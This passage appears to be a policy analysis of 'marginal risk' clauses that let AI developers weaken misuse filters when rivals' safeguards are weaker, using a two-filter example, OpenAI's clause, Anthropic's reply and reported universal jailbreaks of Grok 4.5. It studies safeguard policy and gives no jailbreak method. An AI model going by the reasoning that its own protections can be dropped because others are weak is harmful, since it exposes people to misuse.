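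The objection is strongest when two companies both control access to their models. Suppose each has a filter that stops 90 of the same 100 attackers, the filters fail independently, and no other model would help the attackers. Then 81 people are stopped by both filters. If one company drops its filter, all 100 can use that company's model, and the other company's filter has a value of zero under the formula. The second company could then remove its filter without adding harm, even though the two filters together had prevented 81 units of harm. Less protection can be lost this way with a downloadable Chinese model, because its developer can't restore a filter to copies that people already have.

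OpenAI's clause is not limited to Chinese rivals, so an American company with weak safeguards could also trigger it. This is plausible, since testers found many universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5. OpenAI promises to remain more protective than the rival, which it says will prevent a race to the bottom. But the promise would still allow OpenAI to lower its safeguards to just above the worst developer's.

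Anthropic replies that acting alone can also make the world less safe. It argues that if careful companies paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The blogger thezvi mockingly paraphrased this kind of defence as "because you should see the other guy" in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The policy also commits Anthropic to admit when its models pose serious risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total risk.

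The reply is reasonable for a long pause, which could make a company lose most of its lead, but much less persuasive for a filter that costs little and slows nothing down. Anthropic seems to see the difference, since it decided to keep its weapons filters unconditionally. The reply also lets a company estimate marginal risk when it would profit from a low estimate. Outside testers such as CAISI could check part of that estimate by comparing an American model with its best downloadable rival on the same harmful tasks, but they would still have to guess how many blocked attackers would switch.
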